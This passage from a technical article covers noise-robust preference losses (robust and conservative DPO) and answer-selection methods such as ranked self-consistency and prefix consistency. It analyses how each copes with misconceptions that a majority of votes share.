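If labels flip at random, the average of this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on clean labels. For example, if the right answer's implicit reward is 2 higher than the wrong one's and ε is 0.2, the ordinary loss with the right label is 0.13. The robust loss is −0.54 when the label is right and 2.79 when it is wrong, and weighting these by 0.8 and 0.2 gives 0.13 again. The correction makes each label less informative. By their analysis, robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO on clean labels, which is 2.8 times as much at ε = 0.2 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

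The same correction works for a reward model's loss. The experiment tested the losses on models that continue film reviews, after 40% of the labels were flipped at random. The table shows the average reward of the text the trained models wrote. Training on clean labels gave 0.99 with either method.

| Method | Ordinary loss | Conservative loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
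| Reward model, then PPO | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Robust DPO also did better than ordinary DPO on a dialogue dataset. All these experiments measured the answers that models wrote, so they don't show how well the losses work for selectors.

The larger problem for vote labels is the assumption behind both losses, that every label has the same chance of being wrong and that this chance is below one half. A biased majority violates it. In the example with misconceptions, a single vote is wrong 30% of the time on most questions but 70% of the time on the rest, or 38% overall. Suppose a developer sets ε to 0.38 and uses each vote as a separate label. If a share q of the votes favours one answer, the average loss is lowest when the preference probability for that answer is

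- q with ordinary DPO,
- ε + (1 − 2ε)q with conservative DPO,
- (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε) with robust DPO.

These formulas follow from the losses and are not a published result. For an answer with 70% of the votes, they give 0.70, 0.55 and 1.33. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the robust loss has no minimum and pushes the model towards certainty. This helps on most questions, where the popular answer is right. When the popular answer is a misconception, the loss treats the 30% of votes that were right as noise and pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Conservative DPO makes the model less confident but still favours the popular answer.

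*Robust Preference Optimization* (2024) tested a different method, which trains the language model to match a reward model's scores. The method performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and significantly better on biased data. The test on biased data is more relevant to systematic errors than a test with random flips, but a reward model fitted to votes can also learn the voters' misconceptions.

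### Combining support with other evidence

The last chance to reduce majority bias is when the system chooses an answer. The weighted vote and pessimistic verification, described earlier, combine support counts with a reward model's scores, and both improved selection in tests on real candidates.

Ranked self-consistency learns how much weight to give support. Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, trained a small ranking model on questions with known answers. It uses five features of each distinct answer:

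- its length,
- its support as a share of the most popular answer's (0.4 for 24 in the seating example),
- how close it is in meaning to the other answers,
- whether any step in its solutions strays from the rest,
- how many intermediate steps its solutions have in common.

With 99 samples per question from Llama-3.1-8B, the ranker was 6.8% and 8.0% more accurate than the vote, in relative terms, on two sets of factual questions, and 3.6% more accurate on mathematics. On one factual set, it needed only 18 samples to beat a vote over 99. On questions that combine several facts, the ranker learned to give less weight to an answer's popularity when the solutions behind it had little reasoning in common. But rankers trained on factual questions did much worse on mathematics, and the ranker still failed to select many correct candidates.

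Prefix consistency needs no labels or training. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut off the last quarter of each solution, have the model write a new ending, and check whether the new ending reaches the same answer. An answer that appears both times gets a full vote. If the two answers differ, each gets a smaller vote, which is one eighth of a full vote in the strongest version.

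The method works because right answers tend to reappear more often than wrong ones. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the first attempt is right with probability p. Let r_C be the chance that a right answer reappears and r_W the chance that a wrong one does. When the two attempts differ, both answers get the same small vote, so these votes cancel. With enough samples, the right answer wins if p × r_C > (1 − p) × r_W, or

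p > r_W / (r_C + r_W).

For GPT-OSS-120B on recent competition problems, right answers reappeared 88% of the time and wrong ones 48%. At those rates, a right answer could win with just over 35% of the samples, whereas an ordinary vote would require more than half. For the smaller Nemotron2-9B on science questions, the rates were 45% and 37.5%, so the right answer would still need over 45%.

Iwase and colleagues tested five reasoning models on four benchmarks, and right answers reappeared more often on average than wrong ones in all 20 combinations. The median number of tokens needed to approach the ordinary vote's best accuracy was 4.6 times lower with their method. It saved little or nothing in two cases where a single sample was already nearly as accurate as the vote. The method also helps distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Bahuguna did not find such a signal in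 answer-token confidence, though he tested a different kind of model.

These averages may not hold when many solutions share the same misconception. If a solution to the seating problem ignores rotations from its first line, a new ending will probably reach 120 again. The wrong answer could then reappear as reliably as the right one, and prefix consistency would have no advantage over the ordinary vote.
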